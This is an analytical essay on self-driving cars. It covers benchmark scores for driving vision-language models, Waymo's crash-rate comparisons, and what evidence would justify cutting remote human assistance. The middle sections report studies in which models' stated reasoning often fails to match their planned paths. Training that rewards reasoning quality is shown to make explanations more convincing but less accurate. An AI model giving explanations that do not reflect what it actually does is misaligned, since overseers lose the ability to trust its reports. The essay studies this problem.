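Nvidia's newest in-car model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has only two billion parameters. Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) explains that the model writes out its reasoning only when needed, which saves computing time in routine driving. But like the two-stage monitor that Sinha and colleagues built, it may not reason about a dangerous scene that looks ordinary.

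### Scores on Waymo's rare scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,021 recordings of rare scenes from Waymo's driving logs, each 20 seconds long. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those. The scenes include construction zones, flooded roads, animals, and uniformed people directing traffic.

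A model sees a recording up to a critical moment and plans the next five seconds. Human raters have already scored three possible paths for that moment from 0 to 10. The model gets a path's full rating if it stays close enough to it, and less if it strays:

score = rating × 0.1^(d − 1), when d is greater than 1

Here d is the model's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. Five seconds ahead, at speeds above about 25 mph, the permitted distance is 1.8 metres sideways. If the best path is rated 10 and the model is 2 metres to one side of it, d is 1.11 and the score is about 7.7. The final "rater feedback score" uses the best match among the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and is never below 4.

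Because of this minimum, a car that turns right when all three rated paths turn left still gets 4 points. A model could average 8.1 by scoring 9 on 82% of the scenes and failing completely, with 4 points, on the other 18%.

The table combines the 2025 results from Xu and colleagues with later ones from *DriveMA* (2026) and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). All the results are for the 1,505 test recordings whose ratings Waymo keeps hidden.

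| Model | Reported | Uses a language model to plan? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, adjusted | 2026 | Yes | 8.135 |
| DriveMA-4B | 2026 | Yes | 8.079 |
| Poutine | 2025 | Yes | 7.986 |
| FROST-Drive | 2026 | No | 7.856 |
| UniPlan | 2025 | No | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | 2025 | Yes | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | 2025 | No | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | 2025 | Yes | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | 2025 | No | 7.543 |

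The three highest scores belong to models that use language, but AutoVLA also reasons in language and scored lower than three models that don't. Differences in training explain some of this. Poutine's training rewarded a high rater feedback score, the same measure the test uses, while AutoVLA's training rewarded staying close to the recorded path.

Another comparison shows a smaller advantage. On 438 of the recordings with published ratings, the language-based model in *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) scored 7.96, and RAP, a planner that doesn't start from a language model, scored 7.91. If scores vary by about two points from scene to scene, an average over 438 scenes is typically off by about 0.1, twice the gap between the models. Testing both models on the same scenes reduces that error somewhat, but the gap is still very small. Xu and colleagues raised a simple model's score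 by 0.08 by giving it images from more cameras.

Alpamayo's lead was narrow, but the result is more impressive because Nvidia trained the model on a different vehicle with a different camera layout. The researchers left the model unchanged, converted Waymo's images to suit it, and adjusted how strongly its reasoning influenced its path. This is fairly good evidence that the model's skills carry over to new equipment.

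Even collections of rare scenes contain few extreme ones. *nuReasoning* (2026) grades the difficulty of 20,000 human-checked clips. About 80 of them (0.4%) are in the hardest band, while 81% are in a band for scenes that require a clear adjustment but involve no immediate near-conflict.

### The same model with and without reasoning

The models in the table differ in size and training data as well as in their use of language. Nvidia ran a better-controlled comparison for Alpamayo-R1, training two versions of the same model on the same clips but teaching only one to write out its reasoning.

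| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average path error on hard recorded scenes, best of six attempts | 0.99 m | 0.87 m |
| Simulated scenes in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Simulated scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between close encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |
| Time to produce a plan | 29 ms | 99 ms |

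The simulation used 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each, so six percentage points is a difference of four or five scenes, and one point is less than one scene. The other road users followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the car. The path error is for the best of six attempts, but a real car can follow only one path. Reasoning probably reduced how often the car left the road, but the test is too small to show whether it prevented collisions.

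The extra 70 milliseconds for reasoning are less of a problem, because a car at 65 mph travels only two metres in that time. But the reasoning was only about 40 tokens long, and Nvidia measured the delay on a powerful workstation graphics card. At the same rate, 400 tokens would take 0.7 seconds, in which the car would travel 20 metres. According to an AI-generated summary on Nvidia's page, Alpamayo 2 Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from image to path on the company's in-car computer.

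The improvement may come mainly from training on written explanations rather than from reasoning while driving. The version without reasoning was trained on the same clips but without the explanations, so it had less information to learn from. If so, a car could skip the reasoning step on the road and keep most of the benefit.

Later results don't isolate the effect of reasoning either. In Nvidia's tests, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50 ± 0.13 on 913 simulated scenes, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5, but both models reason, and the difference is within the uncertainty. Nvidia also reports that Alpamayo 2 Edge drove 48.9% better in simulation after closed-loop reinforcement learning, in which a model practises driving and learns from what happens. That gain came from practice, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helps.

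Nvidia's researchers also tested Alpamayo-R1 in a car on city streets and reported that it needed no human intervention. They didn't say how far the car drove or compare the result with another model's. A car that needed help every 50 miles would probably complete a ten-mile demonstration without any.

### Do the answers depend on the picture?

A model can correctly answer questions about driving without using the image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built a test called DriveBench from 19,200 images and 20,498 questions. They gave vision-language models clean images, images damaged in various ways, or no image.

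*Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) notes that the models often gave plausible answers with no proper basis in the image. The questions are part of the problem, because "going straight" was the correct answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour. A model that always gave that answer would get the same score without an image, but it would be wrong at every closed road.

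Newer driving models do use the image, so DriveBench's finding about missing images no longer describes them well. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited video to remove the object that a model had given as its reason for acting, in 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The models stopped mentioning the missing object. Blanking the cameras moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's planned path by about nine metres on average.

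Its question about damaged images is still relevant, since a clean picture with one object removed is much easier to handle than glare or a dirty lens. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites a study in which Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor data. The model's path changed 5.3 times as much when the disturbance also changed its stated reason as when it didn't. A badly damaged image could alter both, so this doesn't show that the new reason moved the path. But a reason that keeps changing could still be a useful warning for the car to slow down or ask for help.

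### Do the stated reasons match the driving?

Driving models that reason in language often don't cope better with unfamiliar scenes. Manalu and colleagues looked at scenes in which a model's reasoning committed it to moving left or right, and checked whether its planned path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its reasoning in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's matched in 71 of 155, no better than chance.

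This may be somewhat unfair to Alpamayo. Its reasoning often describes a small shift within the lane, and on a road that bends right, a car that shifts slightly left still ends up to the right of where it started. Measuring from the centre of the lane would be a better test. But Manalu and colleagues also show individual cases in which editing the image changed the reasoning while the path stayed about the same.

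They also rewrote the models' reasoning without changing the images. Reversing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning moved its path only about 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. AutoVLA and ORION, another driving model, reacted more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) similarly found that two driving models planned nearly identical paths in the same scene whether they were given reasons to brake hard, turn or accelerate, and it calls the reasoning "functionally decorative".

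A driving model can be safer if it ignores its own faulty reasoning. If the text calls for accelerating and the camera shows a pedestrian, the car should follow the camera. *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes this as a trade-off. Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influences its driving, so errors in the reasoning can affect how the car drives. ORION resists such errors, but its text doesn't reliably explain its actions.

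Training affects how well a model's actions match its stated reasoning. When Nvidia's researchers rewarded Alpamayo-R1 only for good reasoning, its reasoning score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of cases in which its actions matched its reasoning fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for consistency raised that share to 85%. A company that judged its model by the quality of its explanations could therefore make them more convincing but less accurate.

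Some of the mismatch may come from the explanations used in training. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) found that when a model is given what the car did next before it writes these explanations, human raters judge them less faithful, and they contain more severe hallucinations. Alpamayo 2 Super's tool for labelling training clips uses the car's future path by default, so its explanations may have the same problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes taking the explanation directly from the records of a rule-based planner that chose the path. The explanation then gives the actual reason for the choice, but the method can teach only what the rules cover, so it probably helps least in unfamiliar scenes.

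### What happened on the road

In December 2025, Waymo published its design, which includes a language-based component, and said that the system on its cars mirrors it. The entries into closed lanes, the flooded car in San Antonio and the collision on 8 May all happened later, so the component did not prevent them. In August, Waymo said such models are "crucial reasoning partners" in scenes such as an officer giving hand signals.

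This is weak evidence against the approach, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many burning cars and closed roads its vehicles have handled correctly with a hint. The language-based component's role in the failures is also unclear. It could have misread the scene, given the right hint too late, or given a hint that the planner overrode. Waymo could find out by replaying the failures and recording the hints. It could also rerun a sample of rare scenes with the component switched off, which would measure the component's value better than any public benchmark does.

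### Could a model answer the questions sent to remote agents?

Remote assistance suits a language model better than steering does. A car can usually wait a few seconds for help, so the model can run in a data centre and be much larger than one that fits in a car. A company can also run many copies at once, which could remove most of the queue of help requests in a blackout like San Francisco's. A car that had lost its connection still couldn't use the model.

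The closest benchmark to coping with unfamiliar scenes is answering questions about driving scenes. Alpamayo 2 Super scored 79.2% on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving videos. The Alpamayo-R1 paper lists 59.6% for the older GPT-4V. Marcu and colleagues, who introduced LingoQA in 2024, reported 96.6% for people, so the error rates are about 21% for Alpamayo 2 Super and 3% for people. On Nvidia's own test of reasoning about rare scenes, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 and Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433, so a specialised driving model isn't necessarily the best choice for this kind of reasoning.

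LingoQA does not test remote assistance, though. Its questions are more varied than "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the people who answered them were not remote agents working a long shift. A company would need to compare the model with its own agents, whose error rate is not public. A good model might well have correctly answered the school bus question that the agent in Austin got wrong.

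The car also has to act correctly on the answer. *Language2Drive* (2026) tests this by giving a driving model the same scene twice with opposite instructions, such as "stop" and "go", and checking whether its path changes to match. The mismatches between reasoning and driving in Alpamayo suggest that companies shouldn't assume a model will drive as its reasoning says it should.

### Why a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes

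A model that checks the car's decisions is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the car. Suppose that, out of 10,000 questions, the car would get 200 wrong and the model 500. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about ten. If the model is wrong on half of the questions the car gets wrong, both are wrong on 100. The model's overall error rate is 5% in both cases, but in the second it misses ten times as many of the car's mistakes.

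Models from the same company are likely to fail in the same situations, because they often share training data and therefore its gaps. A model trained on another model's outputs also copies its errors. Waymo trains its driving system, its simulator and the "Critic" that looks for bad driving from a single foundation model. The company says that a discerning Critic keeps the driving system from evaluating its own driving, but the shared foundation model makes both more likely to misread the same scene.

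Training on text and images from outside driving should reduce the overlap, and so should using a model from another developer. Different sensors can help too. Waymo's language-based component uses cameras, while its fast system also uses lidar and radar, so a dirty lens won't necessarily mislead both. But if something blocks the car's view of a police officer, a remote model that receives only the car's camera images has the same blocked view.

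Operators could measure how often a model and the car are wrong together by sending each of the car's questions to the model as well as to an agent, without letting the model's answer reach the car. Reviewers would then use later video to decide which answers were right. About 3,000 answers without a mistake would show that the model's error rate is probably below 0.1%. If Waymo's agents answer a request every 9.4 miles, as in the middle staffing estimate, its fleet would produce 3,000 requests in less than two hours. Collecting 3,000 questions about school buses would take far longer, and the company most needs to know about shared errors on those questions.

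## Does a good crash record show that human help is unnecessary?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do on similar streets. This is strong evidence that they are good at avoiding collisions, which they do without remote help. It is much weaker evidence about what they would do if nobody responded to their requests for help, because Waymo has always had people on call to respond.

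### The latest figures

Waymo compares its crashes, whoever caused them, with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. In February 2026 it cited 90% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death over 127 million miles, and by November it was citing 95% fewer. The newer figure comes from Waymo's safety page, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

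| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
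| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. Because there were only three serious crashes, chance has a large effect on the estimated reduction. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 99% for the reduction in serious crashes, and from about 79% to 85% for injuries of any kind.

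The serious-injury figure has risen steadily. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) dates the 127 million miles to September 2025. Waymo then reported 92% over 170 million miles, and its June update (Waymo, 2026) gave 94% over 220 million. At the current benchmark rate, each percentage implies about three serious crashes, so the figure seems to have risen because the cars drove another 144 million miles with hardly any more serious crashes. Some recent cases could be missing, though, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify a crash as serious and lists the status as "unknown" when it can't get the report in time.

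### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven too few miles to compare. It then weights each area by how much its cars drive there:

benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of Waymo's miles × human crash rate)

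Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo's cars do 75% of their driving downtown, the benchmark, which weights the human crash rates by where Waymo drives, is 5. A Waymo rate of one injury crash per million miles would then be 80% below the benchmark, but only 64% below the human average.

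People also leave many crashes unreported, while Waymo must report all injuries and airbag deployments to NHTSA. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human injury benchmark by about 47% to compensate. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those comparisons may make its cars look slightly worse than they are.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Nationally, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so comparing Waymo's cars with the lower number makes their crash rate relative to human drivers' look about 1.7 times as high as it is.

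Waymo's researchers have published this method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. In 2025, they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. According to a Waymo summary, they found a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

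### Which criticisms still stand

Independent researchers have largely answered the complaint that Waymo evaluates its own safety. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) wrote *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. They read descriptions of 977 incidents from all companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 68% below the rate for human drivers, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo. They still relied on mileage figures from Waymo.

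The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71. Correcting for unreported injuries would raise 1.27 only to about 1.87, so most of the gap presumably comes from Waymo weighting its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks nearly match after the same correction. Waymo reports that its injury rate in San Francisco is 90% lower than its own benchmark. That rate would still be about 64% lower than the corrected 1.87, although dense streets are a fairer comparison for a city taxi.

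Nearly half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. But empty cars can't explain most of the improvement, because a Waymo car's airbags deploy even when it is empty, and crashes that set off airbags have fallen as much as crashes that injure people.

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so beating it is a lower standard than matching a careful driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) instead used Uber and other ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as the benchmark, but at the time Waymo had reported only about one million driverless miles there. Waymo says no public data would let it compare its cars with ride-hail drivers today for a wide range of crash types.

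Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Weighting the comparison by location largely addresses the concern that Waymo compares easy streets with hard ones, though it can't adjust for time of day. It also doesn't extend the results to snow or freeways, which the comparison leaves out.

### Why Tesla, Zoox and Baidu have no comparable rate

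American companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, but not their mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

Teoh and colleagues counted ten Zoox crashes serious enough to report to the police, including any with a safety driver on board. That would be two crashes per million miles if the cars had driven five million miles, or 0.5 if they had driven 20 million. The Los Angeles Times notes that Tesla and Zoox also claim to be safer than human drivers, which may be true, but the crash reports can't confirm it. This reporting system does not cover Baidu's taxi service in China.

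Since mileage data is missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across all reporting companies. This method can't rank companies by safety, because a company with ten times as many crashes of every type as another would have the same mix.

### What the record measures

Waymo's crash record reflects both the driving system and the conditions in which the company operates it. Waymo chooses the streets, updates the maps, pauses service where it expects floods, retrieves stuck cars and employs remote agents who respond to the cars' requests for help. The company calls remote assistance "part of the reason" it has been able to expand safely.

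The driving system alone clearly accounts for part of the good crash record. If another driver runs a red light, the car has perhaps two seconds to react, which is less time than a remote agent needs to understand the scene. The 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections is therefore very good evidence that the software avoids collisions well. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, which is also very good evidence of this.

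The crash record also covers silent failures, in which the car misreads an unfamiliar scene and nobody helps it. Any injury crashes these failures caused are already in the total, and removing the remote staff would not directly add to them. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes in 271 million miles, so misreadings can't have caused more than that. They probably caused far fewer, since the total includes every injury crash in which somebody else drove into a Waymo car.

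The crash record can't show how many serious crashes the agents' answers prevented. If the cars received one answer every 9.4 miles, the middle estimate from Waymo's staffing, they received about 29 million over the whole record. If one in a million of those questions would have led to a serious injury without an answer, there would have been about 29 more serious crashes without the agents, and the reduction would fall from 95% to about 45%. If the proportion were one in 100 million, removing the agents would have made almost no difference. The crash record is equally consistent with both proportions, because agents were there to answer.

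Federal crash reports don't help identify the crashes in which a remote agent was involved. In the data Teoh and colleagues used, Waymo listed the operator of its driverless cars as "none" while Cruise listed a remote operator or assistant, even though both companies had remote assistants on call.

### How much can a mileage without accidents prove?

If an event happens at random r times per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without the event, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that

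r < 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table shows what the upper limit would mean for a fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026.

| Miles without the event | Highest plausible rate | Events per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | One in 3.3 million miles | 62 |
| 127 million | One in 42 million miles | 5 |
| 271 million | One in 90 million miles | 2 |
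| 1 billion | One in 333 million miles | Fewer than 1 |

Suppose a fleet has driven 127 million miles without ever hitting a road worker in a closed lane. It could still go on to hit one about five times a year, and more often as the fleet grows.

Kalra and Paddock made the mileage argument well known in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Waymo has now driven nearly that far, but it doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison.

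Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. On comparable roads, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about one every 45 million. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of getting through 50 million miles without one. A fleet would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it beats this human rate, so even a perfect 127 million would fall just short. (The requirement is lower than RAND's partly because Teoh and colleagues count every vehicle in a fatal crash.)

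Differences in the rate of less severe crashes show up much sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that detecting a difference takes fewer miles when the events are frequent or the difference is large. Waymo's 6.1 million test miles with safety drivers were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor crashes.

### Each software release is partly a new driver

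The rule of three assumes that the rate stays constant, but every software release can change it. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. It points out that safety researchers do the same for features such as automatic braking, and that smaller groups of miles give less certain results. It relies on separate tests before each release to show that the new software is safe.

Combining the miles driven by older and newer software releases may well understate how safe the average recent release is. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, and a Los Angeles Times analysis also found the rate falling.

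The overall crash rate can still look good when a new software release is much less safe. Suppose earlier software had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over 250 million miles, and a new release has 1.8 per million over its first 20 million miles. The combined rate is 0.69, only 15% above the earlier rate, although the new release's rate is three times as high.

Counting only the newest release's miles avoids this problem but gives much weaker evidence. If a release has been on the road for six weeks, at four million miles a week, it has driven 24 million miles. For a harm that has never happened, the upper limit on its rate is one in eight million miles, instead of one in 90 million with the older miles included. The older miles are still useful evidence about the parts of the driving that the release didn't change, but engineers have to show which parts those are.

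### Harm without a crash

A driverless car can have few crashes and still cause trouble. If it stops whenever it is unsure, it won't hit whatever is ahead, but it may block a fire engine behind it. A company could improve its crash rate by making its cars stop more often, while also delaying more ambulances.

Stopping could also lead to more rear-end collisions, and Waymo's comparison does include those. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars. The confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so there may be no real difference, but there is no sign of a large increase.

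| Event | Does it count in Waymo's injury comparison? |
|---|---|
| A driver hits a stopped Waymo car and somebody is hurt | Yes |
| A driver swerves around a stopped Waymo car and injures somebody else | No, unless something touches the Waymo car |
| A Waymo car delays an ambulance and the patient gets worse | No |
| A Waymo car passes a loading school bus without hitting anyone | No |
| A Waymo car enters a closed lane without hitting anything | No |

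Police crash records leave out vehicles that made no contact in a crash, so Waymo excludes its own no-contact cases too. That is reasonable for comparing crash rates, but it leaves out some of the harm that a badly placed car can cause. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

In November, California's DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter (2026) presents this finding alongside the company's 95% figure in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Both can be true, because the 95% figure covers only surface streets, and a car that drives into a work zone without hitting anything doesn't add to the crash count.

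The lack of injuries in the autumn's 11 closed-lane incidents is also weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. The rule of three is too rough for so few incidents, but an exact calculation gives a 95% upper limit of about 24% for the injury rate, so nearly one in four such incidents could injure somebody.

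## What would justify reducing or removing human oversight?

A driverless car company can reduce human oversight by having fewer remote agents on duty for each car, letting the cars resolve some kinds of questions on their own, no longer answering the cars' questions live but still sending staff to fetch stuck cars, or ending human support altogether. A good crash record can't justify any of these changes by itself, because agents were on call while the cars were driving.

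### What each change puts at risk

| Change | What would probably fail first | Who would bear it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer agents per car | Answers slow down when many cars ask at once | Passengers, other traffic, emergency crews | Waiting times in the busiest hours and in rehearsed emergencies |
| Fewer kinds of question | A car does something wrong that an agent would have prevented | People outside the car, such as road workers | What the car would have done without an answer, for each kind of question |
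| No live answers, but staff still fetch cars | Cars stay stuck until somebody arrives | Other traffic, emergency crews, passengers | How often and where cars would get stuck, and how long staff take to arrive |
| No human support | Nobody responds to a trapped passenger or a police officer | Passengers and public emergency services | A way to handle every such call without a person |

Waymo has probably reduced its agents per car already, since it says that requests per mile have fallen. But judging staffing needs by ordinary days is risky. In the earlier blackout illustration, halving the number of agents tripled the average wait. A manager who saw half the agents idle on most evenings could cut their jobs and notice nothing wrong until the next blackout. Before cutting staff, the company should simulate hundreds of cars requesting help at once.

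Removing human help would be much easier to justify for some kinds of question than for others. A blackout produces many requests about dark traffic lights, so Waymo could collect evidence on them quickly. Questions about stopped school buses are presumably rarer, and a wrong action could kill a child.

Ending live answers would turn some short waits into long ones. If Waymo's cars get an answer every 9.4 miles, the middle estimate based on its staffing, they get about 425,000 answers a week. If cars would get stuck without an answer in 1% of those cases (an invented figure), staff would have to fetch about 4,250 cars a week. If each car waited half an hour, the cars would stand in the road for more than 2,100 hours a week. The California Public Utilities Commission already requires companies to report when staff set out for a stuck car and when they reached it, so it could check the half-hour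 assumption.

A company that weighs only its own costs will tend to withdraw human help too early, because the public could end up doing some of the work. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, wrote for an association of California cities that companies had no legal duty to help at the scene when their cars crashed or blocked a road, which could leave the job to local emergency crews.

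Even a car that never makes a driving mistake would sometimes need human support. A passenger may fall ill, a tyre may burst, or a fire officer may want the car to go somewhere it normally wouldn't, and better driving software does little to help in most of these cases.

### Recording what the car would have done

A company can test whether its cars need remote agents' answers without withholding any. Whenever a car sends a request, its software must record, before the reply arrives, what the car would do if nobody replied, including its path, its speed and how long it would wait before trying something else. The agent then answers as usual, and the car acts on the answer.

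Later, engineers run the recorded decision in a simulator, and reviewers sort it into one of four groups:

- Right anyway: the car would have done what a good driver does, with no noticeable delay.
- Slower but safe: it would have waited, or taken a longer route, without getting in anyone's way.
- Stuck: it would have stopped somewhere and needed a person to get it moving.
- Wrong: it would have broken an important traffic law or put somebody in danger.

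The sorting needs expert review, which Waymo said is also needed to judge stoppages. Reviewers should use the later video without seeing the agent's answer, because that answer may have been wrong. If the car in the Austin school bus case had recorded a decision to keep waiting, reviewers would have marked the car right and the agent wrong. The trial would therefore also measure how often agents make mistakes.

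In a replay, the recorded drivers can't react to what the car would have done instead. The resulting error should be small for a three-second decision and large for a five-minute one.

Earlier answers from remote agents can also make the cars look more independent than they are. Suppose an agent tells one car that a lane is closed, and the company adds the closure to the map that all its cars share. The next 50 cars may then avoid that lane without contacting an agent, but they are still relying on the first agent's answer. Engineers can correct for this by rerunning the 50 decisions with the map as it was before the update.

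If the recorded decisions for some kind of question are almost always right, the company could withhold answers from a random sample of those requests while agents keep watching. The agents could still intervene, since the California DMV requires that a remote assistant be able to bring a car to a controlled stop. This test would show how long the cars wait and how other drivers respond, which the simulator can only estimate.

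### An example with 10,000 requests

All the numbers in this example are invented. Reviewers sort 10,000 requests and estimate how much each outcome would harm everyone affected, including people outside the car.

| Outcome without an answer | Requests | Average cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right anyway | 9,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Slower but safe | 800 | $1 | $800 |
| Stuck | 180 | $200 | $36,000 |
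| Wrong | 20 | $10,000 | $200,000 |

If each answer takes 30 seconds of an agent's time at $30 an hour, it costs 25 cents. Ending all the answers would then save $2,500 and cause about $237,000 of harm, most of it to other people, even though the company could truthfully announce that its cars would have been right or safe in 98% of cases. The 9,000 needless questions cost $2,250, while the 20 wrong actions, only 0.2% of the requests, would cost nearly 90 times as much.

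At these prices, an answer is worth paying for if it prevents a wrong action more than once in 40,000 requests. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the company would need about 120,000 requests without a wrong decision, by the rule of three. Waymo's fleet might produce that many in two days, but reviewing them at two minutes each would take 4,000 hours.

Rare kinds of requests would take far longer to collect. If one request in 1,000 is about a school bus, Waymo's fleet would need more than five years to produce 120,000 school bus requests. Passing a loading school bus is also much worse than the average mistake in the table, so the real requirement would be stricter. A company can therefore justify dropping human help with common, low-risk questions long before it can justify dropping it for rare, dangerous ones.

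### Finding the mistakes that no request reveals

The trial covers only moments when a car asks for help, so it misses silent failures, in which a car makes a mistake without asking. Reviewers watching a random sample of ordinary driving would find these failures very slowly. Suppose the cars have one serious silent failure every 100,000 miles on average. Reviewers would need to watch 300,000 miles to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 10 mph, that is 30,000 hours of video, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person.

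A targeted audit would be much more efficient. Auditors could look at police notices, passenger complaints, hard braking and places where one car behaved differently from the rest of the fleet. They could also look for cases where a car's later sensor data contradict its earlier reading, such as when it finds barriers and parked machinery in a lane it had treated as open. Road authorities' lists of planned closures would be especially useful, because auditors could check every trip past a listed closure and count both the closures the cars handled correctly and the ones they entered, which nobody outside Waymo can do now.

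Auditors can estimate how many mistakes they have missed by running two separate searches. Suppose one search finds 40 mistakes, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The second search found half of the first search's mistakes, so it probably found about half of all the mistakes, which puts the total at about 60. Together the searches found 50, leaving about ten undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same mistakes.

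Once a car stops requesting human help with a type of situation, such as dark traffic lights, nobody sees its mistakes there unless someone checks for them. The software should keep recording every moment when it would previously have requested help, so that auditors can continue to sample those moments.

### What a safety case must add

The trial and the audit describe how past software performed in past conditions. A safety case has to explain why the results will hold after the company withdraws people. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To stop answering questions about dark traffic lights, a company would have to support at least these claims:

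1. The cars notice when a traffic light is dark. (The audit tests this.)
2. They then act correctly without an answer. (The recorded decisions test this.)
3. They still cope when hundreds of lights fail at once and the phone network is overloaded.
4. The next software release won't change any of this.
5. The company will notice if one of these claims turns out to be false, and can put agents back on those questions quickly.

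The last claim requires the company to set numerical limits in advance. For example, the company might promise to restore live answers if auditors find two wrong actions in a month. Without such a limit, it can explain away each mistake.

California already requires a safety case for a deployment permit. In a January 2026 draft of the definitions, *Express Terms* (2026), the California DMV says the safety case must describe what triggers remote assistance, how quickly agents respond, what they can see, and the average and longest delays in the connection. Under the deployment rules, companies must also explain what the car can do if the connection fails. Full answers would describe much of what happens without agents, but none of these requirements covers how often the agents' answers prevent harm.

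The department's review has limits. The department may consult outside experts, but according to its statement of reasons, companies do not have to submit all their evidence, only explain how it supports the case. It also declines to prescribe a single safety standard, because several recognised approaches exist. Inside Global Tech notes that the rules forbid an "unreasonable risk" without defining one. This gives the department a lot of discretion and companies little guidance on how good their evidence has to be.

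The required testing cannot replace a safety case. California's DMV requires at least 50,000 test miles before it will approve a light vehicle for deployment. If a car drove that far without making a particular mistake, the mistake could still happen as often as once every 17,000 miles, or about 240 times a week in a fleet that drives four million miles a week.

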